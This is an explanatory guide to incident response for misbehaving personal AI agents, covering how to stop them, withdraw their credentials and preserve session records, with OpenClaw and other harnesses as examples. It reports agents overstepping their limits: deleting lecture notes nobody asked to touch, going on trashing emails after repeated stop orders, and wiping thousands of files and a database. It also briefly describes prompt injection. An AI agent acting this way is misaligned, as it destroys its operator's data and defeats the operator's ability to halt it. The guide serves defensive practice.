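# Incident response for a misbehaving personal AI agent: stopping it, preserving its logs and reviewing its sessions

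## What an agent incident is, and the parts of an agent a responder must know

A personal AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act for one person, such as by reading and sending mail, changing files, using a browser or running commands on a computer. Its operator is the person who runs it and gave it that access. Incident response is the work done after the agent does something its operator did not want, from stopping it to deciding whether it should run again. The practice comes from computer security, where incidents usually start with an intruder, but a personal agent can also cause one while doing an ordinary task.

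Early in November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, described such a case on X. Before going to lunch, he had asked Claude, an Anthropic model running as an agent with access to his files, to update the page numbers in an old set of constitutional law notes. According to NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*, he came back to a message in which the agent reported deleting the final syllabus for his Fall 2026 course and all the top-level class notes from 2023. It had not restored them. It had also found one wrong citation (page 485 should have been 484) but had not corrected it. The agent asked whether he could recover the files from Dropbox, and he recovered all of them through Dropbox's version history.

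Baude later clarified that he had given no instruction to tidy or reorganise files, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo's report on the lost lecture notes. He did not disclose which version of Claude he was using, and the reason for the deletion remains unknown. The agent could delete the files because Baude had given it access to the folder. Nothing in the published accounts supports the idea that it bypassed its restrictions, as the Tom's Hardware headline *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* suggests.

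### What counts as an incident

An agent incident is an action by the agent that its operator did not want and would have prevented, given the chance, whether or not anyone was at fault or meant harm. This excludes harmless extras. For example, an agent checking page numbers might make a scratch copy of the notes, which few operators would have stopped even though nobody asked for it. Some actions that the operator formally approved are still incidents, such as when someone clicks "allow" on a command without seeing that it will empty a folder.

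A wrong answer becomes an incident only when the agent acts on it. If the agent had only told Baude, wrongly, that page 485 was correct, he would have had time to check. The same error would become an incident if the agent, for example, mailed the wrong reading to the whole class.

In a near miss, the unwanted action never takes effect. Some agents can hold a risky action until the operator authorises it. If the operator refuses a deletion at that point, there is nothing to repair, but the cause deserves the same attention as if the deletion had gone through. Baude's case was not a near miss, because the files were lost and he recovered them only because Dropbox had kept earlier versions.

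In a break-in, somebody gains access that nobody gave them. A thief who reads the operator's mail with a copied password has broken in, but the agent has done nothing. Break-ins and agent incidents overlap in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its operator. The agent is still acting with its own legitimate access. An attack is therefore best treated as one possible cause of an agent incident, alongside a misread request or a lost instruction.

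The agent's access is usually legitimate, so a responder learns little from evidence of who logged in and from where. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) frame the central question as what the agent did compared with what the user requested, knew or intended. To answer it, a responder needs some knowledge of how a request becomes an action.

### One request, from message to record

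Gruber and Hilgert studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computer or a rented server and talk to through Telegram, WhatsApp and similar services. They installed version 2026.2.2-3 on a Debian Linux virtual machine, read the source code, and compared disk images taken before and after each action. Suppose an OpenClaw operator sends Baude's request by Telegram.

1. **Message.** The harness, which is the software around the model, receives the text. In OpenClaw a permanently running process, the gateway, does this and assigns the message to a session, meaning one continuing conversation. The work that the message sets off within the session is a run.
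2. **Context window.** The harness assembles what the model will read: standing instructions, stored notes about the operator, descriptions of the available tools, the earlier conversation and the new message. The context window is the limited amount of text that the model can take in at once. Whatever is missing from it cannot guide the model's next step, even if the operator typed it an hour ago.
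3. **Model.** The harness sends this text to the model, which commonly runs on a provider's servers. The model returns text for the operator, a request for an action, or both.
4. **Tool call.** Such a request is a tool call. It carries the name of a tool, the arguments (for a deletion, perhaps a shell command with a folder name) and an identifier. The model itself cannot delete anything. The harness carries out the call, with whatever rights it has on the machine.
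5. **Result.** The harness hands back the output with a flag for errors and, for shell commands, sometimes an exit code and a duration. It adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop goes round until the model answers without asking for another action.
6. **Session record.** The harness stores the messages, tool calls, results and whatever reasoning the provider exposes. It also keeps a runtime log, a separate list of its own events such as starts, errors and tool executions.

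Each result in the session record repeats the identifier of its call, so a responder can match the two and check whether a deletion the model requested went through. The agent's chat message about the deletion is much weaker evidence, because it is more text from the same model. However, OpenClaw does not keep the context window as the model received it, and the settings and stored notes that went into it may have changed before anyone looks. Gruber and Hilgert count the missing context window among the limits on any reconstruction.

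### What lasts beyond one request

When a conversation outgrows the context window, the harness replaces older parts of the session with a summary, a process called compaction. The summary may omit an instruction such as "ask me before deleting anything", and the model then works without it. OpenClaw marks each compaction in the session record, so a responder can check those points when an agent seems to have lost an instruction.

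An agent can also start a subagent, which handles part of a task in its own session. The first instruction in that session's record is labeled "user" even though the main agent wrote it, so a responder who trusts the label will blame the operator for the main agent's request.

Scheduled jobs are tasks that the harness starts at a set time without a new message, so one may restart the agent hours after an operator halts the current run. They can also be hard to spot. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw may respond to a request for a reminder by either creating a scheduled job or editing HEARTBEAT.md, a file of periodic tasks, depending on the context the model receives, so a responder has to check both.

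Memory files carry information from one session into later ones. OpenClaw inserts a curated file, MEMORY.md, into the model's standing instructions, and tells the agent to read its two most recent daily notes when a session starts. The agent writes some of this material itself, so a mistaken belief or a planted instruction from one session can remain in these files, and starting a new session does not remove it.

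The harness uses credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) to reach the model, the mail account and the chat services. Anyone who holds a copy of a credential can use it, so switching off the agent doesn't disable copies elsewhere. Only revoking the credential, which means cancelling it at the service that issued it, disables every copy. Where the harness keeps its credentials depends on the version, so any path or command in this field needs a version or a date beside it. Gruber and Hilgert found the model provider's keys in a file named auth-profiles.json, while OpenClaw's *Incident response*, a checklist in the product's documentation, refers to model and API keys in SQLite databases.

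### The order of response

The response has eight steps. The right-hand column gives the nearest match to each step in Special Publication 800-61, the standard American guidance on incident response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology released the third revision on 3 April 2025 (NIST, 2025).

| Step | What the operator does | Nearest match in NIST's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halts the run and anything else the harness could start | Containment |
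| Withdraw access | Revokes credentials and disconnects accounts | Containment |
| Preserve | Copies session records, runtime logs, memory files and settings | Collection of incident data |
| Reconstruct | Builds a timeline of tool calls and their effects | Incident analysis |
| Find the cause | Works out why the agent acted as it did | Root cause analysis |
| Repair | Restores what it is possible to restore and offsets the rest | Eradication and recovery |
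| Tell | Informs the people affected and reports where necessary | Notification and communication |
| Restart | Decides whether the agent runs again, and with what access | Checks before return to normal operation |

Containment of a personal agent means withdrawing its access to prevent further harm, whether or not the agent is still running. The NIST guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), uses the word more broadly for anything that keeps an incident from expanding. Offsetting, in the repair step, means taking a compensating action, which is a new action that makes up for one that nobody can undo, such as sending a correction after a wrong message.

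The steps overlap in practice. Microsoft's security team, writing about AI systems in general, advises stopping ongoing harm first and investigating during containment. OpenClaw's checklist is shorter: contain, rotate credentials (replace them with new ones), audit, and collect material for a report. It puts collection last, which is late because the operator's records may change in the meantime. It also leaves out repairing the damage and telling the people affected.

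Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to use whichever life cycle suits them, so a home-made sequence would be compatible with their guidance. They dropped step-by-step procedures from the third revision because the details change too often and vary too much between technologies. Much of their advice also applies to one person with one agent, including writing down one's own actions during the response and checking a backup before restoring from it. They accept that many incidents will never need the formal custody procedures of a criminal case, but they still treat the collected data as evidence.

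The guidance fits less well where it assumes an intruder. All seven of the examples of an incident that Nelson and colleagues give begin with an attacker. Their definition, taken from a 2014 US statute, covers an occurrence that jeopardises information or an information system "without lawful authority", or one that violates law, security policy or acceptable-use policy. Baude's files became unavailable, but he had given the agent its access, and a private person seldom has a written policy for an agent to violate. Arguably his permission covered only page numbers, which would make the deletion an incident, but the wording of the definition does not settle this. Their broader term, "adverse event", covers negative consequences whatever the cause, so it fits the deletion more easily.

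Newer guidance for AI systems still largely assumes an attacker. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) usefully points out that an AI incident need not involve malware, a stolen credential or a network intrusion, but it still defines an AI security incident as a compromise through "AI-specific attack vectors". OpenClaw's checklist likewise tells the operator to report what the attacker sent and what the agent did. Baude could have reported only what the agent did.

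The assumption affects decisions as well as vocabulary. Against an intruder, Nelson and colleagues advise balancing quick recovery against the value of observing the attacker. They describe organisations that divert an attacker into an isolated environment to gather evidence, at the risk of more damage during the delay. An operator whose own agent is deleting files has no attacker to identify, and the harness is already recording the tool calls, so watching for ten more minutes mostly gives the agent time to delete more files. Eradication also differs because there may be no malware to remove and no breached account to close, but the operator still needs to search scheduled jobs and memory files for anything that could let the problem return.

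Trying to reproduce an incident is also a poor way to study it. Microsoft's team writes that in conventional software the same input produces the same bad output, so responders can find the defect and prove that the fix works. Gruber and Hilgert fixed every variable they could control, but OpenClaw still behaved differently from run to run. Meghnagi and colleagues conclude that investigators must rely mainly on reconstructing events from logs. A personal agent's session record is therefore close to irreplaceable.

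### When the steps conflict

Stopping an agent usually doesn't conflict with preserving evidence, because stopping a process takes seconds and normally leaves the session record on the disk. When the two do conflict, the first priority is to stop continuing harm to people or to things that cannot be restored. Preserving evidence comes next, followed by repairs that can wait.

If an agent is sending messages in its operator's name, or emptying an inbox as one did in February 2026, the responder has to stop it by the fastest means available, even if that loses whatever the harness held in working memory. If the agent is only filling a calendar with junk entries, which the operator can delete later, and stopping it would destroy the record, the responder can reasonably spend a minute copying the record first.

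Repairing an agent can erase evidence, but people are tempted to do it before saving the evidence because it feels like progress. The version of OpenClaw that Gruber and Hilgert tested deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old when it starts up, so a restart on Tuesday may remove Sunday's log. Some repairs have deadlines, however. If a bank can recall a mistaken payment only until five o'clock, the operator should call the bank first and copy the files afterwards.

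This rule was easy to apply in Baude's case. The agent had finished and was waiting for a reply, and nothing in the accounts suggests that the damage was still growing. He had time to save the conversation and the session record before restoring anything from Dropbox. Prothom Alo reported that the agent had also offered to try the recovery itself. An operator in that position should decline, because the agent would be working on the same files with the same access before anyone knew why it had deleted them.

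## Stopping the agent

When an operator types "stop" into a chat with an agent, the message may go to the model or to the harness. If it goes to the model, it is added to the context window, and the agent keeps running until the model reads it and responds with something other than another tool call. If the harness recognises the message as a command, its code ends the loop of model calls and tool calls, regardless of what the model would have done next. Models usually follow a stop instruction once they have read it, but this isn't guaranteed, so an operator should stop the agent through the harness wherever possible.

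### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, sent four messages to an agent that was clearing out her email, and none of them stopped it. The agent, OpenClaw, was running on a Mac mini, and she was messaging it from her phone. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox before she tried it on her real one. She asked it to check the real inbox too and suggest what it would archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (her posts are reproduced on Willison's blog; Willison, 2026).

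Her real inbox was much larger. Yue said that its size triggered compaction and that the agent lost her instruction to wait. When someone on X suggested that the agent had other instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

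Screenshots Yue posted on 23 February show that she asked the agent at 6:00 pm what was going on and whether it could describe what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing shell commands. It had labelled one of them a "nuclear option", which would trash everything in the inbox from before 15 February that was not on its list of emails to keep. The comment on another was "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

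Yue then ran to the Mac mini. She later told the agent that she couldn't get it to stop until she "killed all the processes on the host", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. In its apology, the agent said it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

Her message at 6:00 understandably asked for an explanation, but she did not tell the agent to stop until a minute later.

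The screenshots do not show why the three later messages failed. The harness may have held them until the run was over, or the model may have received them and carried on. The session record could help settle this by showing whether her messages entered the conversation before or after the later tool calls.

### What happens to a message sent during a run

OpenClaw allows only one active run per session, so its queue mode determines how it handles messages that arrive while the agent is working. OpenClaw's *Command queue* defines the four modes in version 2026.6.9 as follows.

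| Queue mode | When a message sent during a run takes effect |
|---|---|
| `steer` (the default) | After the current tool calls finish, before the next call to the model |
| `followup` | After the run ends, with each message starting a later turn of its own |
| `collect` | After the run ends, with the waiting messages combined into one turn |
| `interrupt` | Immediately: the harness aborts the run and starts a new one on the newest message |

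Under `followup` and `collect`, a request to stop deleting emails reaches the model only after the deleting is over. `steer` delivers the message sooner, but it doesn't abort a tool call that is already running. If the model has issued a shell command that loops through the whole mailbox, that loop is one tool call, so the operator's message doesn't reach the model until the loop ends. The agent's comment about looping until everything old was gone suggests that at least one of the commands in Yue's case worked this way. Some runs can't accept steering, and in those cases OpenClaw holds the message until the run ends.

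`interrupt` is the only mode in which any message halts the work. It also starts a new run on that message, so the model is active again with the same tools. An operator who writes "what are you doing?" ends the deletion, but the agent then composes an answer and may look things up for it.

The operator can change the mode for one session by sending `/queue interrupt` as a standalone message, or set it in advance for a particular chat service. If the agent can delete or send things, it seems worthwhile to set this mode in advance for the chat service on the operator's phone, but any follow-up message, such as "also check the spam folder", will then abort the run.

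Repeating a message doesn't speed up its delivery. By default, OpenClaw keeps up to 20 waiting messages per session and then replaces the oldest with short summaries, so if a user sends many stop requests, some may reach the model only as summaries. The published accounts of Yue's case don't include her OpenClaw version or queue mode, so it is unclear which of these rules applied.

### Stop phrases

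OpenClaw compares incoming messages with a list of stop phrases, and the harness aborts the run if one matches. Some version of this list existed before Yue's incident, but Yue had never sent the word "stop" on its own. According to PC Gamer, a reader on X told her that doing so aborts a run, and that she should repeat it if several tasks were waiting.

Version 2026.2.24 expanded the list. The notes for its beta release (OpenClaw, 2026) include new phrases such as "stop openclaw", "stop action", "stop run", "stop agent" and "please stop", along with stop words in languages such as Spanish, Chinese and Arabic. The harness also began to ignore punctuation at the end, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!", and to treat "do not do that" as a stop command. The notes don't mention Yue, but the current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, contains all three of her orders almost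 verbatim, including the unusual "stop don't do anything". Her screenshots probably influenced the list.

The stop phrase works only if it is the whole message. "Stop" aborts the run, but OpenClaw treats "Stop, that's my real inbox" as an ordinary message and handles it according to the queue mode. This strictness is useful because operators also write things like "stop when you reach March", and looser matching would abort the run in the middle of a legitimate task. Frightened people tend to explain, but an operator should send only the one word and put any explanation in a later message.

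A stop phrase travels from the phone through the chat service to the Gateway, and if any link is down, the harness never receives it.

### What each way of stopping leaves running

An agent's work can continue outside the run that the operator aborts, and each way of stopping misses something.

| Way to stop | Who or what carries it out | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the agent in an ordinary message | The model, once the harness delivers the message | Everything, until the model reads the message and complies |
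| Abort command, such as a stop phrase or a key | The harness | Background processes, other sessions, scheduled jobs and possibly subagents |
| Ending child processes (programs the harness started) | The operating system, on the operator's order | The harness and the model, which can issue the same command again |
| Stopping the service | The harness and the computer's service manager | Detached processes, requests that remote services have already accepted, and work saved for the next start |
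| Disconnecting the network | The operator, at the machine or router | Commands that change local files |
| Powering off | The operator, at the machine | Requests that remote services have already accepted, agents on other machines, and work saved for the next start |

Background processes are commands that the harness starts and leaves running while the model does something else. OpenClaw's instructions for aborting a run have a separate step for these processes, in which the operator asks the agent to run a kill command with the process identifier. This method relies on the model, which is awkward when the model's behaviour is the problem. Someone at the machine can instead end the process directly, through Activity Monitor on a Mac or Task Manager on Windows. It is best to abort the run first, because otherwise the model may respond to the failed command by trying again.

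A subagent may keep running after an abort because it has a separate session. OpenClaw's `interrupt` mode aborts the active run of the session that receives the message, and the instructions for aborting a run do not mention subagents. An operator should assume that subagents are still running until a check shows otherwise. Version 2026.6.9 allows up to eight subagent runs at once by default, so there may be several to check.

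Scheduled jobs usually remain until someone deletes them. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, they run inside the Gateway process, which stores them in a database, so they return when the Gateway restarts. Aborting a conversation does not cancel a schedule that the agent created during it. Some operators also use the computer's own scheduler to start the agent, and it will keep doing so even when the Gateway's job list is empty.

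Waiting for a time limit is not a realistic way to stop an agent. OpenClaw's default limit is 60 minutes for a scheduled agent job that runs in its own session, and its general limit for a single agent turn is 48 hours.

Killing the Gateway process may not keep it stopped if it runs under a supervisor, a program that restarts another program when it dies. An installed Gateway runs under launchd on a Mac, a systemd user unit on Linux or a Scheduled Task on Windows, according to the how-to site AllThings.How. If an operator copies Yue's remedy and kills only the Gateway process, the supervisor may treat this as a crash and restart it. The command `openclaw gateway stop` avoids this by going through the service manager, and the operator has to run it on the machine that hosts the Gateway. If somebody started the Gateway by hand in a terminal, pressing Ctrl+C there is enough, and OpenClaw itself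 won't restart it.

Putting the computer to sleep stops the agent only temporarily, because the Gateway resumes its work when the computer wakes. Suspending a single process instead of ending it serves a different purpose, which is to help preserve the records.

An operator has fewer ways to stop an agent hosted by a vendor. The agent runs on the vendor's computers, so the operator cannot kill its process or unplug the machine, and closing the browser tab may leave the agent working. The operator can use whatever stop control the vendor provides and can also revoke the agent's access through the mail or file service. OpenClaw on a rented server has some of the same limits. Switching off a laptop does not stop it, but the operator can shut down the server from the hosting company's control panel. It helps to find these controls before they are needed.

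### Restarting is not stopping

Restarting OpenClaw may not stop a misbehaving agent. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026) release notes list the resumption of eligible interrupted tasks after a restart as an improvement. This helps when a power failure interrupts an agent halfway through a long report, but an agent that was emptying an inbox may also resume doing so.

OpenClaw's *Restart recovery* describes how this works in versions after 2026.10.9:

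1. When the operator stops or restarts the Gateway, it records which sessions are working and then aborts their runs.
2. At the next start, each interrupted main session receives a new input. This tells the agent that the Gateway restarted, and that it should check the state of whatever was in progress and then continue.
3. Messages that were still waiting in the queue follow after that input, in order of arrival.

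If the operator's own protest was among the waiting messages, such as "Please stop deleting my emails", it would come after an instruction to carry on. The operator may also not see why the agent has started again, because the Control UI, OpenClaw's browser interface, hides the resume input from the chat. The input stays in the session record.

An agent can resume its work even after a forced kill or a power cut, which gives the Gateway no time to record anything. OpenClaw saves an identifier for each run when it accepts the work, and at the next start it looks for runs that never finished. If a supervisor is in place, it can restart the process and the agent can resume without the operator doing anything.

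OpenClaw's earlier documentation, from between versions 2026.9.2 and 2026.10.9, described a restart that first waited for active work to finish, for up to five minutes by default. An operator who restarted the Gateway to halt a deletion could therefore have let the deletion continue for up to five more minutes.

The simplest way to keep a run from resuming is to abort it before stopping the Gateway. OpenClaw does not resume idle or finished sessions, and the earlier documentation describes a cancellation by the user as final. The operator therefore sends "stop", confirms that the run has ended, and then stops the Gateway. If the abort doesn't work, the operator can stop the Gateway anyway and leave it off, since nothing resumes until it starts again.

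According to the current documentation, the operator can limit what OpenClaw resumes at the next start by setting the environment variable `OPENCLAW_GATEWAY_RESTART_RESUME_SCOPE` (a setting that the program reads when it launches) to any short label. OpenClaw then resumes only work recorded under the same label. For all other sessions, it clears the saved marker and discards waiting messages. The operator can set the variable for the first time after an incident, because OpenClaw treats unlabelled work as belonging to a different scope.

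The variable has to be set in the Gateway's environment, which for an installed service means the service definition. Setting it in a terminal window is not enough. The variable also doesn't apply to scheduled jobs, which follow their own rules after a restart. The documentation for the earlier versions describes recovery as always on, so on those versions an operator has to rely on aborting first and keeping the Gateway off.

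Updating OpenClaw to try to fix the agent is a bad idea at this stage. An update restarts the Gateway. If an interactive update fails, OpenClaw opens a repair tool that starts another coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, to diagnose and fix the installation. This second agent would then be changing a machine that the operator is trying to preserve.

### Claude Code and Hermes Agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually runs in a terminal, and someone must be at the keyboard to use its controls. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, as it stood in May 2026, Esc stops the current response or tool call partway through and keeps the work done so far. In OpenClaw, by contrast, a steered message takes effect only after the running tool call finishes. Esc doesn't stop Claude Code's background subagents, which require the user to press Ctrl+X followed by Ctrl+K twice within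 three seconds. Exiting Claude Code is more thorough because it also ends background commands.

The `/stop` command in Nous Research's Hermes Agent works differently in chat services and in the terminal. In a chat, it kills all background processes and interrupts the running agent. In the terminal, it kills only the background processes, according to Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference*. An operator who learned the command in a chat could wrongly expect it to interrupt the agent in the terminal too.

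To stop Hermes in an emergency, the operator needs both `/stop`, which ends the current work, and `/pause`, which keeps more from starting. Nous Research describes `/pause` as a global emergency stop, but it only holds back new work, including scheduled jobs. Work in progress finishes normally, so an agent halfway through a deletion would complete it. `/restart` doesn't help either, because it waits for active runs to finish.

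Some Hermes features can also restart a stopped session. One is the heartbeat, a prompt that the harness sends at intervals to any idle session, including one that someone has just stopped. The operator can switch it off with `/heartbeat pause`. In Slack threads, the operator has to type `!stop` instead of `/stop`, because Slack blocks slash commands there.

Hermes is more cautious than OpenClaw after a restart. When it loses a turn (the agent's work on one message), it can pause the conversation and offer a `/discard` command, which drops the turn without running it again. Nous Research explains that only the operator knows whether the request should be sent again. This is the safer default for an agent that was doing damage, although it is less convenient after an ordinary crash. `/discard` also releases the messages that were waiting behind the lost turn, so it helps to remember what they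 were before using it.

### What a minute costs

How much a quick stop saves depends on how fast the agent is working. In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. It had been told to copy files, repair the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The last one cleared out an old test folder containing 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location on the computer. The cleanup followed the junctions and deleted the working files behind them, removing around 55,550 files in all.

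The figures are the developer's own account, from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes. If they are right and the files were lost at a steady rate, 48,000 files in 103 seconds is about 466 a second, so roughly 28,000 would be lost during a minute's walk to the computer.

Suppose the developer had been away from the desk and noticed the problem after 20 seconds. A one-minute walk back to stop the agent would have ended the deletion at 80 seconds, with about 37,000 of the roughly 48,000 files gone. An abort command sent from a phone in five seconds would have ended it at 25 seconds, with fewer than 12,000 gone, provided the command ends the running tool call. If the cleanup was a single tool call, an ordinary message delivered after that call would have saved nothing.

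Yue's agent was far slower. It trashed or archived hundreds of emails over at least the three minutes between her first and last messages. Even 1,000 emails in that time would average less than six a second, so her run to the Mac mini was worthwhile. In the developer's case, everything would have been gone before the equivalent of her third message.

An agent wiped a company's production database in nine seconds, according to Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'*. No operator could be expected to react in that time, so only access limits that are already in place can help against an agent that fast.

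An operator who is away from the machine should send the stop command first, then head to the machine without waiting for a reply. Once there, the operator should stop the service and then end any remaining processes it started. If revoking the agent's access to the account takes only a few taps on the phone, that may be quicker.

### Checking that the agent has stopped

A message in which the agent reports that it has stopped is weak evidence, and so is silence in the chat. A closed window proves little as well, since the work runs in the Gateway and not in the program used to talk to it. OpenClaw's page on automations makes the same point, that an empty client process is no evidence that a Gateway run has ended. The operator should look at the following:

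1. **The harness.** `openclaw gateway status` shows whether the Gateway is running. In Hermes, `/agents` lists active agents and running tasks, and `/status` shows whether the agent is at work in the current session.
2. **The processes.** The operating system's process list shows commands that outlived the run. In Yue's case the one to look for was `gog`, the command-line program that the agent was using to reach her mail.
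3. **The session records.** No new tool calls should be appearing, in the main session or in any subagent's. The operator should only read these files at this stage and leave them unchanged.
4. **The schedules.** If the Gateway is still running, the operator should check which jobs are enabled and when the next one is due.
5. **The affected account or folder.** The operator should open it from another device, note the number of emails in the trash or files in the folder, and count again a few minutes later.

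The last check is the most important because it measures the harm directly and doesn't rely on the harness to report correctly. If the Gateway is still on, the operator should repeat the count after the next scheduled job is due, since a job may go an hour between runs.

If the Gateway has restarted, the operator should also check the session record for the resume input, since the chat view doesn't show it.

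The number may keep changing even after the Gateway is off and no related process is running. The mail service may still be working through a bulk request it accepted earlier, or the agent may have created a filter that deletes new mail as it arrives. A second copy of the agent could also be running on another machine with the same credentials. The operator can't stop any of these from the first machine and has to act through the account itself.

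## Withdrawing the agent's access

Stopping the agent on one computer doesn't contain it if something else can use the same access or someone can start it again, and an operator can't safely rule out either possibility.

The agent's credentials keep working after its process ends. When an operator connects software to a Google account, Google issues an access token that works for a limited time. The software can also obtain a refresh token and later exchange it for new access tokens, as Google explains in its developer documentation. A second machine with a copy of the refresh token can usually get new access tokens too.

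It is easy to copy an agent's credentials by accident. Huang (2026) found in *OpenClaw Threat Model* that OpenClaw kept tokens and API keys in unencrypted files, so a backup of the operator's home folder may contain working credentials. Old copies can still work. For example, Microsoft does not cancel a refresh token when software exchanges it for a new one, and most of its refresh tokens last 90 days by default.

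Other people can also restart the agent. Aborting a run leaves the Gateway on, so an agent in a family group chat may start a new run when a relative asks it an unrelated question.

### Revoking, rotating and narrowing

Revoking a credential disables every copy of it. This is usually the right choice for the account the agent is harming, because the operator loses only access they don't currently want the agent to have. Revocation doesn't retrieve anything the agent has already taken. Google warns that a disconnected app may keep the data the user shared with it.

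Rotation, or replacing a secret with a new one, suits secrets that other things depend on, such as the Gateway token that the operator's phone and laptop both use. Rotation protects against other people who hold the old secret, but the agent has the same access as before if the operator pastes the new secret into its settings.

Narrowing the agent's access leaves it some permissions, such as reading mail but not deleting it. Google calls these permissions scopes, and a token for Google Calendar can't access Google Contacts. An existing token keeps its scopes, so the operator generally has to remove the app's access and authorise it again with fewer scopes. Narrowing is enough when the operator knows which permission caused the harm and nobody else holds the credential. The operator seldom knows both in the first hour, so narrowing is mostly useful when restarting the agent.

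The operator can also restrict the agent's tools in the harness. OpenClaw, for example, can deny an agent its shell and file-writing tools. This is weaker than narrowing the credential because it affects only that installation, and a copied token would still work elsewhere.

### What a password change leaves working

Changing the account password may not disconnect the agent. Most services connect apps through OAuth, the standard behind the screens where users allow an app to use their account. The app receives a token instead of the password, so the provider decides whether a password change cancels the token.

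| What the agent holds | After the user changes the password |
|---|---|
| Google token that includes mail access | Stops working, but an open IMAP mail connection may last until its access token expires, usually within an hour |
| Google token for the calendar alone | Keeps working |
| Script built on Google Apps Script | Keeps working, even if it reads mail |
| Microsoft token from a password sign-in | Stops working |
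| Microsoft token from a sign-in without a password | Keeps working |
| Microsoft token for a "confidential client" | Keeps working |

The mail and script rows follow Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*. The policy doesn't cover app passwords, which are separate passwords for individual programs, so the operator should delete those too. At launch, Google (2016) limited the policy to tokens with mail scopes and exempted apps in its business marketplace. The calendar row comes from *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid when changing*, a help page from Nylas, a company that connects apps to mail and calendars.

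An agent with separate Google authorisations for mail and calendar could therefore lose access to mail but keep access to the calendar. The operator would see the mail errors and might reasonably conclude that the password change had worked.

A confidential client is an app that can keep its own credential secret, typically because it runs on a server. Many hosted agents are confidential clients, so they may keep sending mail from an Outlook account after the owner changes the password. According to Microsoft's table, a user can end every kind of token listed by explicitly revoking their refresh tokens. Microsoft notes elsewhere that access can continue for a while after revocation starts, so the operator should check the sent folder again a few minutes later.

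For a Google account, the operator opens the linked apps page, selects "Access to your Google Account", picks the app, and chooses "See details" and then "Remove access". The same page lists two other kinds of link that are easy to remove by mistake. Removing "Sign in with Google" only stops automatic sign-in to the app. Removing a "Linked account" ends Google's access to the app but does not affect the app's access to Google. One app can have several of these links.

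A password change is still necessary if the agent knew the password, for instance because the operator had saved it in the agent's browser.

### OpenClaw's steps

After stopping the process, OpenClaw's checklist continues as follows.

1. **Close network exposure.** Setting `gateway.bind` to `"loopback"` makes the Gateway accept connections only from its own machine. The operator also turns off Tailscale Serve and Funnel, which make the Gateway reachable from a private network or the public internet.
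2. **Freeze who may message the agent.** Setting `dmPolicy` to `"disabled"` makes OpenClaw ignore all direct messages. The operator also deletes any `"*"` entry from the lists of allowed senders, since it admits everyone.
3. **Rotate the Gateway's token or password.** Anyone who holds it has full control of the agent.
4. **Update remote clients.** Every other machine that connects to the Gateway needs the new secret.
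5. **Rotate provider credentials.** These include the WhatsApp, Slack and Discord credentials and the model provider's keys.

An agent set to ignore all direct messages will presumably also ignore a stop phrase sent from the operator's own phone, so the operator should confirm that the agent has stopped before changing that setting. Under the checklist, the agent may still respond in groups when someone mentions it. Limiting it to mentions filters out messages meant for other people, but a permitted member can still start a run by mentioning the agent. The operator should also copy the settings file before editing it, because an earlier change to the file may have contributed to the incident.

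Rotating the Gateway token may require a restart, which could resume the interrupted work. OpenClaw's instructions from May 2026 require a restart in every case. According to the OpenClaw checklist as of September 2026, a new token takes effect without a restart if the authentication mode stays the same, but a password set through an environment variable still requires one.

The May instructions end with a test that the old credential can no longer connect. This test is useful, but it misses connections that are already open. Before version 2026.3.31, rotating a paired device's token did not close its existing connections, according to GitLab's *GHSA-wwc3-c577-533m* (2026), an advisory since withdrawn as a duplicate. On those versions, the operator needs to stop the Gateway to close those connections.

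Paired devices need a separate check. `openclaw devices list` shows them, according to OpenClaw's documentation, and `openclaw devices revoke` cancels a device's token for one role. The Gateway can run commands on a Mac paired as a "node", so an agent on a rented server may be able to change files on a computer at home.

OpenClaw's checklist doesn't name mail or cloud storage accounts, which is its biggest gap. Yue's agent reached her inbox through `gog`, a separate program with its own authorisation. An operator who rotated only the credentials on the checklist could leave that authorisation in place.

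### An inventory for any agent

The operator needs a list of everything the agent can reach, including accounts it didn't use in the incident. AI Investigations' *First Hours*, a playbook for the first four hours of an AI incident, recommends compiling the list from configuration files, memory and the accounts' authorisation pages, and then verifying it. The playbook warns that operators routinely underestimate how much access they have granted.

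| Area | What the agent may hold | How to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail and calendar | App authorisation, app password | Remove the app's access and delete the app password |
| Cloud storage | App authorisation, or a synced folder on the computer | Remove the authorisation and disconnect the computer from syncing |
| Code hosting | Access tokens, SSH keys (files that log a computer in) | Delete each one at the hosting site |
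| Payment | Saved card, payment key, shop login | Freeze the card, delete the key and sign out all sessions |
| Messaging | Bot token, or a linked-device login | Replace the bot token or unlink the device from the phone |
| Model provider | API key or subscription login | Delete the key or end the login at the provider |
| Paired devices | Device token, permission to run commands | Remove the pairing |
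| Browser | Cookies for every site where the profile is logged in | Sign out all sessions at each site |

Synced folders are easy to overlook because the agent may have no credential for the storage service. If the agent deletes a file in a synced folder, the sync program deletes it from the other devices too.

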